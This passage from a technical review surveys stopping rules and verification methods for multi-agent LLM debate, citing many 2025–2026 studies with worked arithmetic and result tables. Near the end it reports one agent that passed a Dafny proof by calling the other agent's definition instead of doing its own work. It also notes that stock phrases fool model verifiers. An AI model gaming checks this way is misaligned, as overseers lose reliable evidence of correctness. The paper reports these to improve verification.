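Kaesberg and colleagues recommend agreement rules for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning. The evidence for voting comes from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSR, since the two kinds of rule scored almost the same on StrategyQA. Agreement rules scored one to five points higher than voting on knowledge questions, but some results had standard deviations of about five points across three runs. The strictness of the agreement threshold mattered little. On MMLU, accuracy was 53.2% with a threshold of 50%, 54.6% with 66% and 54.2% with unanimity.

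Such early agreement may mean only that the agents accepted the first draft. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that agents often refined the first speaker's answer instead of proposing their own. When every agent had to write its own draft first, StrategyQA accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across the seven rules, though it barely improved under the 50% agreement rule.

Agreeable agents can also prevent a decision. Under approval voting, each agent could vote for as many answers as it liked. Agents often approved every answer, and 59% of these debates ended without a decision.

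Unanimity is weak evidence that an answer is correct, even when the agents come from different companies and write their first answers separately. *From Debate to Decision* tested a unanimity rule in debates of up to four rounds among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. On the worst of eight MMLU-Pro subjects, 32.1% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A majority vote after debate was wrong 33.3% of the time on its worst subject, so early stopping probably did not cause these errors. But the system acted on the unanimous answers with no sign that so many were wrong.

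### A threshold on the consensus score

If a debate produces no short answers to count, the system can stop when a judge model's consensus score reaches a threshold.

A formula can sometimes replace the judge. In *Mol-Debate* (2026), a system for designing molecules, each agent selects several candidates from a shared pool. The score for two agents is the number of candidates both selected, divided by the number at least one selected. The group's score is the average over all pairs of agents. Suppose two agents each select A and B, and a third selects A and C. The first two score 1 together, and each scores 1/3 with the third, so the group's score is 0.56. The debate ends when the score is high enough and only one candidate remains, or when it reaches the cap.

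A stopping threshold has to suit the scores a particular judge gives. If successful debates usually score about 0.7, a threshold of 0.85 makes most of them run for the maximum number of rounds. If the judge gives nearly every debate 0.95, the same threshold ends nearly every debate after one round, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Stability between rounds

A stability rule ends the debate when the agents stop changing their positions, even if they still disagree. This lets a system distinguish a deadlock from a debate that ran out of time. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulated jury stopped after three voting rounds in a row without a changed vote. If the jurors were still divided, the system reported a hung jury. Deliberations were capped at 150 turns but lasted 44 to 72 on average, depending on the model and the instructions.

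Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, use a rule that also covers agents who swap answers. Two agents built on different models answer separately, and the system stops at once if they agree. Otherwise they debate until they agree or one of these things happens:

- Both agents keep their conflicting answers for two rounds in a row.
- The agents exchange answers twice in a row, so that A and B become B and A, then A and B again.
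- The debate reaches the cap.

In each of these cases, the system adds agents. Some answer without seeing the debate, others review it, and a weighted vote decides. The rule works on one question at a time and needs no answer key, but it still treats the pair's agreement as sufficient. When the two agents agreed at the start, they were right more than 75% of the time.

Hu and colleagues use a statistical stability rule for their groups of seven agents. After each round, the system takes these steps:

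1. For every question in the dataset, it counts how many of the seven agents are right.
2. It fits a statistical model to those counts. An ordinary binomial model would give agents the same chance of being right on every question. A Beta-Binomial model lets that chance vary, and Hu and colleagues combine two of them. One part can then describe questions that most agents get right, while the other describes questions that most get wrong.
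3. It compares the fitted distribution with the one from the previous round, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Suppose the model gives agents less than a 50% chance on 40% of the questions after one round and on 43% after the next. The curves are then 0.03 apart at that point.
4. It stops if the distance has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, or after ten rounds.

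The rule requires a low distance in two rounds because a drop in one round may be temporary. With Gemini-2.0-Flash on JudgeAnything, a test of judging images and text, the distance fell below 0.05 by the third round, rose again, and did not settle until the sixth.

Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule stopped the debate after two to eight rounds, or about five on average. Stopping early never improved accuracy over the full ten rounds, and lowered it by at most 1.03 percentage points. With Gemini on JudgeBench, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 shortened the debate from ten rounds to six, and raising it to 0.20 shortened it to four.

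A deployed system probably can't use the rule as Hu and colleagues describe it, because counting how many agents are right requires an answer key. The rule also fits its model to counts from the whole dataset, so it appears to stop discussion of every question in the batch after the same round. A builder could still use it on a calibration set to choose a fixed number of rounds. Counting agents that match the majority, instead of correct agents, would remove the need for an answer key, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

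The method may offer little even for choosing a fixed number of rounds. With Gemini, debates of exactly three rounds scored within 0.61 points of the adaptive rule on all six benchmarks, and the average difference was about 0.3 points. The paper describes the adaptive rule as using fewer rounds on average, but in its results the rule used four to eight rounds, compared with three for the fixed debates.

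Stability also doesn't show that the answers are correct, because groups on JudgeBench settled both when all their agents were right and when all were wrong. The overall distribution can stay the same while answers change. If ten groups move from all wrong to all right and ten others move the opposite way, the distance between the old and new distributions is zero.

### A sequential test on consensus scores

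*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Andrea Morandi, Cisco) applies Wald's test to a judge model's scores to decide whether the agents have converged. Each score adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total. With both error targets at 5%, the boundaries are again 2.94 (consensus) and −2.94 (no consensus). If the total reaches neither boundary within eight rounds, the system returns its best available answer and marks it as capped.

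The test needs a probability density for each kind of debate. Morandi uses Beta distributions, which have two parameters and cover the numbers from 0 to 1. In the paper's worked example, scores follow Beta(3.5, 6) without convergence, with an average of 0.37, and Beta(6, 3) with convergence, with an average of 0.67. A score s then adds

2.5 ln(s) − 3 ln(1 − s) − 0.577

A score of 0.85 adds −0.41 + 5.69 − 0.58 = 4.71 (with unrounded figures), which ends the debate at once. A score of 0.20 adds −3.93, which also ends the debate, but with a finding of no consensus. A score of 0.65 adds only 1.50, so the agents hold another round. If that round scores 0.70, it adds 2.14, and the total of 3.64 ends the debate.

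Morandi chose these densities so that the simulated debates would take a planned number of rounds on average, and did not fit them to real scores. In the simulation, the test took 2.38 rounds and identified the kind of debate correctly 98.3% of the time. Stopping at the first score of 0.85 or more took 6.79 rounds and was correct 79.5% of the time.

That comparison understates how well score thresholds can work, because its threshold of 0.85 is far above the average score of a converged debate. Under the same densities, comparing only the first score with a threshold of 0.52, where both kinds of debate are equally likely, would be correct about 83% of the time. Morandi also simulated a stability rule that stopped when two successive scores differed by at most 0.05. It did no better than chance, but the simulation drew each round's score independently, so a small change between rounds could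 not indicate convergence.

Scores in a real debate are correlated from round to round because the agents respond to what they said before. When Morandi simulated a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds, the two error rates rose from less than 2% to about 7%, above the 5% target.

### The test on real debates

Morandi then ran debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 also acting as the judge. Each method attempted the same 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MMLU. For each benchmark, Morandi fitted new densities to debates on 40 other questions. One density now described debates that ended with a right answer and the other described those that ended with a wrong one, so the test was for correctness as well as agreement.

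| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Calls per question | Seconds per question | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, vote of three | 99.0% | 1 | 3 | 10.0 | 200 |
| GSM8K, five-round debate | 99.0% | 5 | 15 | 42.2 | 199 |
| GSM8K, sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 | 12.1 | 200 |
| MMLU, vote of three | 94.4% | 1 | 3 | 12.0 | 198 |
| MMLU, five-round debate | 93.8% | 5 | 15 | 52.5 | 195 |
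| MMLU, sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 | 116.1 | 191 |

On GSM8K, the sequential test averaged 4.06 calls per question, compared with 15 for the five-round debate. Each round of the test took four calls, three for the agents and one for the judge. The test stopped after one round on 98% of the questions, and on those questions the agents gave only their first answers and did not debate. The method was then a vote among three answers with an extra call to a judge. A plain vote used even fewer calls and matched the five-round debate's accuracy.

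On MMLU, the test reached the cap on 99.5% of the questions and used 32 calls, about twice as many as the five-round debate. The judge's scores were as high for wrong answers as for right ones, averaging 0.95 and 0.93 in the fitted densities. Such scores add almost nothing to the total, so it stayed between the boundaries. Morandi treats the calibration as a useful warning, because a builder could use it to see before deployment that the judge's scores were uninformative. A judge that reads the whole debate instead of only the final positions might do better, but Morandi did not test one.

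No difference in accuracy within a benchmark is statistically significant. Morandi estimates a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points on the difference between two methods, and calculates that the drop from 99% to 97% is about 1.4 standard errors. The experiment therefore gives much clearer evidence about cost than about accuracy.

The calibration sets were also very small for this purpose. At 99% accuracy, 40 GSM8K questions should produce less than one wrong debate on average, and at 94% accuracy, 40 MMLU questions should produce two or three. Each debate supplies several scores, but they are not independent, so the densities for wrong debates are estimated from very little data.

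The GSM8K results suggest that the fitted densities were overconfident. A single score of 1.00 added 267 to the total, far beyond the boundary of 2.94. Yet six of the 200 answers were wrong, and only four debates ended without the test detecting consensus, so it must have accepted at least two of the six wrong answers, although the target was to accept at most 5% of debates with wrong answers.

### A trained moderator

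A builder can train a model to decide when to stop instead of choosing a formula. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains a moderator that reads the question and the latest replies from two debaters, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer. The moderator has to answer if the debate reaches the five-round limit.

Training used reinforcement learning on recorded debates over 1,000 questions with known answers, half from GSM8K and half from MMLU. The moderator could earn up to three points for each decision:

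- one point for a response in the correct format
- one point for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer, or for continuing when neither had it
- one point for stopping with the right final answer

Stopping with the right answer usually earned all three points. Continuing earned two points if neither debater was right, but only one if a right answer was already available. The moderator learns when to stop from these rewards instead of using a threshold that the builder set. It needs the answer key only during training.

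Hu, Wan and colleagues also tested the two skills separately. In one version, the moderator decided when to stop, but a majority vote or an untrained judge chose the final answer. In another, the moderator chose the answer, but every debate lasted three rounds. All the models in the table are Llama-3.1-8B. AMC and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and the last column is a simple average.

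| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 83.4% | 16.9% | 33.6% | 67.4% | 62.6% | 52.8% |
| Debate, majority vote | 79.0% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Debate, untrained judge | 80.0% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 52.8% |
| Trained stopping, majority vote | 79.4% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% | 52.3% |
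| Trained stopping, untrained judge | 80.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 54.1% |
| Three rounds, trained choice of answer | 81.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% |
| Trained stopping and choice of answer | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% | 57.3% |

Better stopping alone added 0.3 points on average with a majority vote and 1.4 points with an untrained judge. Using the trained moderator only to choose the answer, with every debate lasting three rounds, did not help on average. The full moderator was 3.2 points better than the best partial version, so stopping and choosing seem to depend on each other. This makes sense because the moderator receives only the latest replies, so it may be unable to choose the right answer if a debater has abandoned it by the third round.

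In one recorded debate, both debaters first chose the right option, "friendship", but the untrained moderator let them continue. One debater then argued that none of the options fitted perfectly and switched to "luxury", which the moderator accepted. The trained moderator stopped the debate earlier and returned the right answer.

Most of the gain came from the moderator choosing better among the answers in the debate. On 500 MMLU questions, the debates with the untrained moderator produced a right answer 385 times, but the moderator chose a wrong one in 77 of those. With the trained moderator, a right answer appeared in 351 debates, perhaps because it stopped sooner, but it chose a wrong one in only 15 of those.

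The trained moderator also reduced token use. On MMLU, its debates used about 4,000 tokens per question, compared with 13,200 for debates that ended in a majority vote and 485 for a single agent. About eight independent answers would therefore use as many tokens as one moderated debate, but Hu, Wan and colleagues do not compare the moderator with a vote over eight answers. Their majority vote is a weak baseline because two debaters who disagree produce a tie.

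The results with other models were mixed. When the debaters were the stronger Qwen-3-30B and the moderator was still a Llama model, accuracy on MATH500 was 59.6%, compared with 47.0% for an untrained judge. On GSM8K, the same system scored 93.6%, slightly below the 93.8% of a single Qwen agent. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter moderator beat an untrained judge of the same size on GSM8K, MMLU and StrategyQA but did worse on AMC and MATH500. The training questions included no competition mathematics, so the moderator's skill may not transfer to questions unlike those it was trained on.

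### Setting a rule for a new system

To test stopping rules, a builder needs to run debates on a calibration set, preferably from the system's own subject. Each debate should continue to the hard cap even if the agents agree early, and the system should record every answer and score after each round. The builder can then test any rule that uses only those records without calling the agents again.

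Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates for calibration, but the number that end in a wrong answer matters more than the total. If debates are right 95% of the time, 100 of them produce about five wrong answers, and collecting 50 wrong answers would take about 1,000 debates. A builder can reduce the number of debates needed by including harder questions, but must then account for users asking easier ones.

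Before choosing a threshold, the builder should check whether the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. When the signal is agreement, two measures from *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) apply to questions on which the agents initially disagreed. The consensus rate is the share of these questions on which the agents end up unanimous, and the consensus correctness rate is the share of those unanimous answers that are right.

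Suppose agents answer 200 questions. They agree from the start on 120 and get 114 of those right, or 95%. They first disagree on the other 80 but reach unanimity on 60 after debate, a consensus rate of 75%. They get 42 of those 60 right, a consensus correctness rate of 70%. Across all 180 unanimous answers, accuracy is 87%. A rule that treats these answers alike would not account for the much lower accuracy of those reached after debate.

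To test a consensus score, the builder can compare the scores of debates that ended in correct answers with those of debates that ended in wrong ones. If the two sets look alike, as they did on MMLU in Morandi's experiment, no threshold on that score will help, and the system needs a different signal or a fixed number of rounds.

If the signal is informative, the builder can replay several thresholds and round caps on half of the debates, choose the combination that uses the least compute while keeping accuracy acceptable, and test it on the other half. The builder should also compare it with a plain vote over first answers and a fixed debate of two or three rounds, since these often did as well as more elaborate rules. A lower cap shortens the longest waits but leaves more debates unfinished. In Morandi's simulation, lowering the cap from eight rounds to four raised the share of debates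 stopped by the cap from less than 1% to about 8%.

The builder also has to decide what the system does when a discussion reaches the cap. It can't always return the majority answer, because there may not be one. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that after one round of ordinary debate, no answer had a majority on 15.2% of the questions in one dataset and 14.2% in another, up from 0.4% and 5.6% before the debate. The system could then return the most common first answer, if there is one, or bring in more agents, as Liu, Yao and colleagues do. If neither is reliable enough, it can pass the question to a person, as *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes for debates that reach the cap without enough evidence that the answer is right.

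## Checking answers against tests, sources and independent work

A stopping rule is unlikely to catch a wrong answer that the agents agree on, because all its signals come from the agents. A verifier that only rereads the answer has the same weakness, since it adds another opinion about the same text, often from a similar model. A check provides new evidence when its result depends on something outside the answer, such as the output of a program or the wording of a contract.

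Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, illustrate the difference between voting and checking sources with a task that asks for a company's 2025 revenue from its final report. Two attempts answer 100 million US dollars, using the figure from a draft. A third answers 120 million US dollars, using the figure from the final report. A vote would return 100 million dollars. But the version history shows that the final report replaced the draft, and the source file's metadata gives the currency as euros. The correct answer is 120 million euros, which none of the attempts gave.

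### What a passed check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Running code or tests | The program works on the inputs tried | The tests miss the case that fails |
| Recomputing a figure | The figure follows from the chosen inputs | The inputs are the wrong ones |
| Reading the cited source | The passage supports the answer | The passage is false or out of date |
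| Formal proof | The program meets its formal specification | The specification misstates the requirement |
| Repeating the work | Two agents reached the same result | Both made the same mistake |

Tests may become less reliable as the agents improve. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that wrong programs from more capable models passed the tests more often on three sets of programming problems, perhaps because the errors these models still make are subtler.

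A recomputed figure depends on which inputs are chosen. Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents*, give the example of a mining company's claim that reused or recycled water made up 55.82% of its operational water use over seven years. Dividing the total for reused or recycled water across all operations (1,099,107 megalitres) by the total for operational water use (1,968,929 megalitres) gives 55.82%. But the table has a second row labelled "operational water use", for mining operations only, and dividing by that total gives 74.8%.

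A program should do the division, because a model can write out a calculation and still get it wrong. In the published extract of the agents' working, one step divides 1,999,107 by 1,968,929 and gives 55.82%, but the correct result is 101.5%. The mismatch may come from a digit miscopied in the paper, but running the line as code would have exposed it either way.

A source can support a false answer. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026) gives the example of a passage that calls Sydney the capital of Australia. The passage supports the answer "Sydney", although the capital is Canberra.

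A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, which no set of tests can do. A proof also differs from an argument that a verifier has tried and failed to refute. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a project in economic theory that used an AI verifier to try to refute claims. The author warns that this process would have missed a flawed lemma that both the proposing model and the verifier accepted, or a claim that held only for the one random seed used in a numerical check.

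An agent that repeats the work should not see the first result, because the conformity experiments showed that models readily adopt answers they are shown. It should also start from the original material rather than the first agent's notes, so that it doesn't repeat any mistakes in them.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose 80% of a system's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

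- right and accepted: 80 × 0.95 = 76
- wrong and accepted: 20 × 0.40 = 8
- right and rejected: 80 × 0.05 = 4
- wrong and rejected: 20 × 0.60 = 12

Of the 84 answers the verifier accepts, 76 are right, so its precision is 90.5%. It rejects 16% of all answers, and a quarter of the rejected answers are right.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier's gain as its precision minus the accuracy of the unchecked answers. The gain here is 10.5 points. Precision depends on the questions as well as the verifier. If only 40% of the answers were right, the same verifier would accept 38 right answers and 24 wrong ones, for a precision of 61.3%. A builder therefore can't assume that precision measured on easier questions will hold on harder ones.

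*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, gives measured rates for two verifiers of mathematics answers. The last three columns of the table apply each verifier's rates to a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Answers rejected | Rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95.0% | 40.0% | 90.5% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
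| Language model on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 90.9% | 26.2% | 49.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 99.2% | 51.0% | 61.5% |

The language model would be about as precise as the verifier in the worked example, but half of the answers it rejected would be correct. AceMath-7B-RM would accept almost no wrong answers, but it would reject more than half of all answers. The wrong answers it was tested on were correct answers that researchers had altered, so it may miss more of the mistakes models make naturally.

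Some model verifiers are also easy to fool. According to *Checking the Checkers*, single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average acceptance rate for wrong answers to 80.6% with Llama-3-70B and 14.6% with GPT-4o.

Adding judges may not help, because the same wrong answer often fools many of them. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote over several checks lowers precision if it increases the acceptance rate for wrong answers relative to the rate for right answers.

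If the verifier in the worked example checks each answer three times and its verdicts on right answers are independent, the majority accepts 99.3% of right answers, up from 95% with one check. If half of the wrong answers never pass a check and the other half pass 80% of the time, one check accepts 40% of wrong answers but the majority accepts 44.8%, and precision falls slightly, from 90.5% to 89.9%. If every wrong answer had the same 40% chance of passing each check, the majority would accept only 35.2% of them and precision would rise to 91.9%. The judges Iyengar studied lowered precision in this way on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

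### Why a revise-until-accepted loop needs a cap

A system has to do something with the answers its verifier rejects, and many systems simply try again until one passes. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If attempts at a question are independent, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending with a right, accepted answer after at most N attempts is

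(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

In the worked example, a is 0.76 and s is 0.84. If every question is equally hard, the chance is 76% with one attempt, 88.2% with two and 90.1% with three. It can never exceed the precision, a / s, which is 90.5%.

Real questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent is always right on 80 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 20. A single attempt gives the same figures as before, but repeated attempts give very different ones.

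| Most attempts allowed | Questions with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 92.6% | 86.2% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80.1% |

Each new attempt at one of the 20 hard questions gives a wrong answer another 40% chance of passing. Without a cap on attempts, wrong answers to all 20 eventually pass, and the system is as accurate as if it had no verifier. It also loses the warning that repeated rejections would have given. Most systems fall between the two cases, and accuracy declines more slowly when a verifier that rejects an answer once tends to reject it again.

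Lu and colleagues ran such a loop with 144 solver-verifier pairings, allowing up to ten attempts and keeping the last one if the verifier accepted none. A pairing's gain, measured from a single round of checking, predicted how much the loop improved accuracy, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three. But the gain is an imperfect guide to the size of the improvement, since in the table above it is 10.5 points even though the uncapped loop does not improve accuracy.

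A loop that revises rejected answers instead of starting again can also make right answers wrong. The verifier in the worked example rejects 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so one round of revision raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than a third of the subversion rate.

A weaker verifier might accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it checks 100 answers, 80 of them right, it still looks useful as a filter, because 87.5% of the answers it accepts are right (its precision). But it also sends 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones back to the agent. If the agent corrects 20% of those wrong answers and spoils 30% of the right ones, it gains 2.4 right answers and loses 7.2, so accuracy falls from 80% to 75.2%. If the loop continues at the same rates until every answer has passed, accuracy recovers only to 77%.

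If the loop reaches its limit and returns the last attempt as though the verifier had approved it, the user can't tell that the answer failed every check.

### MACE and the choice of verifier

MACE, built by Saha and colleagues, checks claims against tables using an approve-or-revise loop. A planner writes the steps, an executor carries them out and proposes a verdict, and a verifier either approves the result or asks for a correction. The executor can also send an unclear plan back to the planner. The system stops when the verifier gives a final verdict or after eight conversation rounds, whichever comes first.

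The table compares three versions of MACE with a single model reasoning step by step. SemTab contains claims about scientific tables, and FinDVer contains claims about long financial documents.

| Test and model | One model | Planner and executor | With the same model as verifier | With GPT-20B as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemTab, Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| SemTab, Llama-8B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
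| SemTab, Qwen-72B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SemTab, Qwen-235B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| FinDVer, Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| FinDVer, Llama-8B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| FinDVer, Qwen-72B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| FinDVer, Qwen-235B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Adding the same model as a verifier changed scores by at most 0.02. GPT-20B helped the two small models much more, but the table has no row for GPT-20B working alone, so it may have been better at the task than the models it checked. On the financial documents, GPT-20B made both large models slightly worse. Judging by these scores, the choice of verifier seems to matter more than the feedback loop, which Saha and colleagues present as protection against errors that spread from step to step.

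In tests of 37 models on nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues similarly found that verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, and least when a model checked its own answers. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Some newer models may gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

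### VeriHarness: gathering evidence on long tasks

No single test covers the whole result of a long task, such as building a financial model or writing a legal memo. VeriHarness, from the University of Cambridge and Google, checks individual claims within the result. It starts from ten independent attempts at the task and uses the same model that produced them as the verifier. The verifier can open the task's source files and run code but has no access to a reference answer or the marking scheme.

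Zhang and colleagues first looked at how much agreement among the ten attempts was worth. They compared 1,692 claims in attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at banking, law and consulting tasks from a benchmark called APEX-Agents. When all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they differed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. The harness therefore treats disputed and unanimous claims separately:

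1. A disagreement resolver takes the disputed claims. It picks the check that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, runs it, and eliminates every value that the evidence contradicts. It judges this informally and does not calculate probabilities.
2. A consensus challenger takes the claims on which all attempts agree. It thinks of ways each could be wrong and tests the likeliest, for example by recomputing a total from the raw data. It also looks for requirements that every attempt missed.
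3. A fresh context of the same model receives both sets of findings, without the conversations that led to them. It chooses the best attempt, lists the corrections that the evidence supports and marks whatever remains unsettled.
4. The system applies the corrections and delivers the result with a record of each claim, check and verdict.

The resolver and challenger work at the same time and can't see each other's findings. Both can use eighteen short guides, called skills, that describe how to read each type of file and where errors tend to occur.

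All methods in the table worked from the same ten attempts. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of office and programming work.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that reads all ten | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Judge that compares attempts in pairs | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Agent with the same files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
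| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Best of the ten, chosen with the grader's scores | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Agent with the same files and tools, with revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |

VeriHarness scored higher than every rival method on all five benchmarks with both Gemini and Claude. Language models graded much of this work, which could distort the scores. On the spreadsheet benchmark, a program instead compared the cells with a reference workbook. There, VeriHarness with revision scored 4.9 points higher than a single attempt when using Gemini and 4.2 points higher when using Claude. These gains were substantial, though smaller than those on the other benchmarks.

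Access to evidence explains only part of the advantage, since an ordinary agent with the same files and tools did worse. Much of the rest came from the skills. Without them, the full harness scored 51.3 with Gemini and 53.8 with Claude, less than a point above the ordinary agent with revision. Putting the resolver and challenger in one context lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

The skills matter because the challenger has no rival answer to point it towards an error. It never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right, but it also upheld errors that the attempts shared. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. Zhang and colleagues also had the model write its own skills after seeing how graders had marked its failures. On both benchmarks they tried, it learned not to treat a matching recomputation as confirmation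 of the shared answer.

### Verify, Then Vote: checking the cited passages

Grainulation, which makes software tools, ran a smaller test on one computer. Five models, each with about two to seven billion parameters, searched Wikipedia or research abstracts, answered a question and cited up to three passages. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then received one sentence stating an answer and one cited passage, and judged whether the passage supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither. A fixed rule started with the majority answer and could switch only to an answer with a supporting passage.

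On 1,000 questions, accuracy was 77.1% with a plain majority vote and 85.0% with the rule. The rule could make a difference on the 526 questions where some models were right and others wrong. On those questions, it fixed 91 of the vote's errors and introduced 12 new ones, raising accuracy from 71.5% to 86.5%. Part of the gain came from ties, which the vote broke at random and the rule broke in a fixed order.

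The 12 new errors were enough for the rule to fail its safety test. Grainulation had set a limit in advance that the rule should change no more than 5% of the vote's correct answers to wrong ones. The rule did this to 12 of 376, or 3.2%, but allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 5.5%.

Grainulation also removed the cited passages or replaced them with unrelated text, and 76 of the 91 fixes disappeared. The checker was therefore using the passages for most of the fixes, though the other 15 may have come from its training.

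A revised rule kept the majority answer whenever a passage supported it. On 547 questions where five different models disagreed, it fixed 73 errors and introduced three. It replaced 0.75% of the vote's correct answers with wrong ones, with an upper limit of 2.2%, and so passed the test. But these same questions had prompted the revision, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule would do on new ones.

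Both rules may be unnecessary when a strong judge is available. When Sonnet read all the answers and passages and chose an answer, it was right on 93.9% of the first 526 questions and cost less than the original rule, which was right on 86.5%. The fixed rule's advantage is that its decisions are easy to audit. Grainulation proved that the rule can replace a right answer with a wrong one only if a source check supported the wrong one, so anyone investigating such an error can start with that check.

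### When two agents formalise the same text

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had pairs of agents turn eligibility rules for clinical trials, such as a minimum age, from ordinary prose into code. One agent, the specifier, wrote a formal definition of who is eligible. The other, the implementer, wrote a program to decide eligibility. The proof checker built into the Dafny language then tested whether the program always gave the same result as the definition.

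In the first design, both agents received the same list of conditions, already extracted from the text. The proof checker accepted 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt. This was weak evidence that the conditions were right, because the agents could not read the text differently.

In the second design, each agent read the original text for itself. The implementer received the names and types of the definition's variables, but not its thresholds. Maji tested four pairings on 96 trial documents and left out cases where an agent failed to produce usable output.

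| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | One agent missed conditions | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even two copies of one model agreed on only 59.3% of the documents. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in their prompts. The specifier had to read the text literally, while the implementer had to infer what the trial's organisers intended.

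The same difference complicates the comparison between the second and third rows. Agreement fell from 53.0% to 14.3% when the stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, moved from implementer to specifier, but each model's prompt also changed, so Maji cannot tell how much of the fall comes from either change. The study also has no answer key, so Maji cannot tell which agent is wrong when two contradict each other, or whether agents that agree share an error.

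Agreement fell sharply as documents became more complicated. With two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, it was 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions, 52.8% for four to seven, and 15.4% for eight or more. This is roughly what happens when two answers count as agreeing only if every condition matches. If two agents agree on each condition 89% of the time, independently, they agree on two conditions 79% of the time but on all ten of ten conditions only 31% of the time. A system that repeats long work should therefore compare the results item by item, so that a mismatch on one item doesn't hide agreement on the rest.

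A proof could pass even when the implementer had not done its own work. In one case, GPT-4.1-nano wrote a program that called the specifier's definition and returned its result, so the program was certain to match the definition. Maji caught this by searching the program for the definition's name. Without that case, agreement in the third row falls to 13.2%. Such a search would miss a less direct shortcut.

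In another case, the two agents agreed on conditions that no patient could meet. Maji found this by deliberately changing the definition, for example by shifting a threshold, and testing whether the proof checker rejected each altered version. A builder can check ordinary tests the same way, by adding known errors to a program and counting how many the tests catch.

### Verification failures in the logs of agent systems

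The experiments above tested carefully designed checks, while logs of working agent systems show how often agents check badly or stop at the wrong time. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a catalogue of such failures in 2025, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, MAST draws on more than 1,600 logs from seven agent frameworks and sorts failures into fourteen types. These types fall under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

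Several of the types concern checking and stopping:

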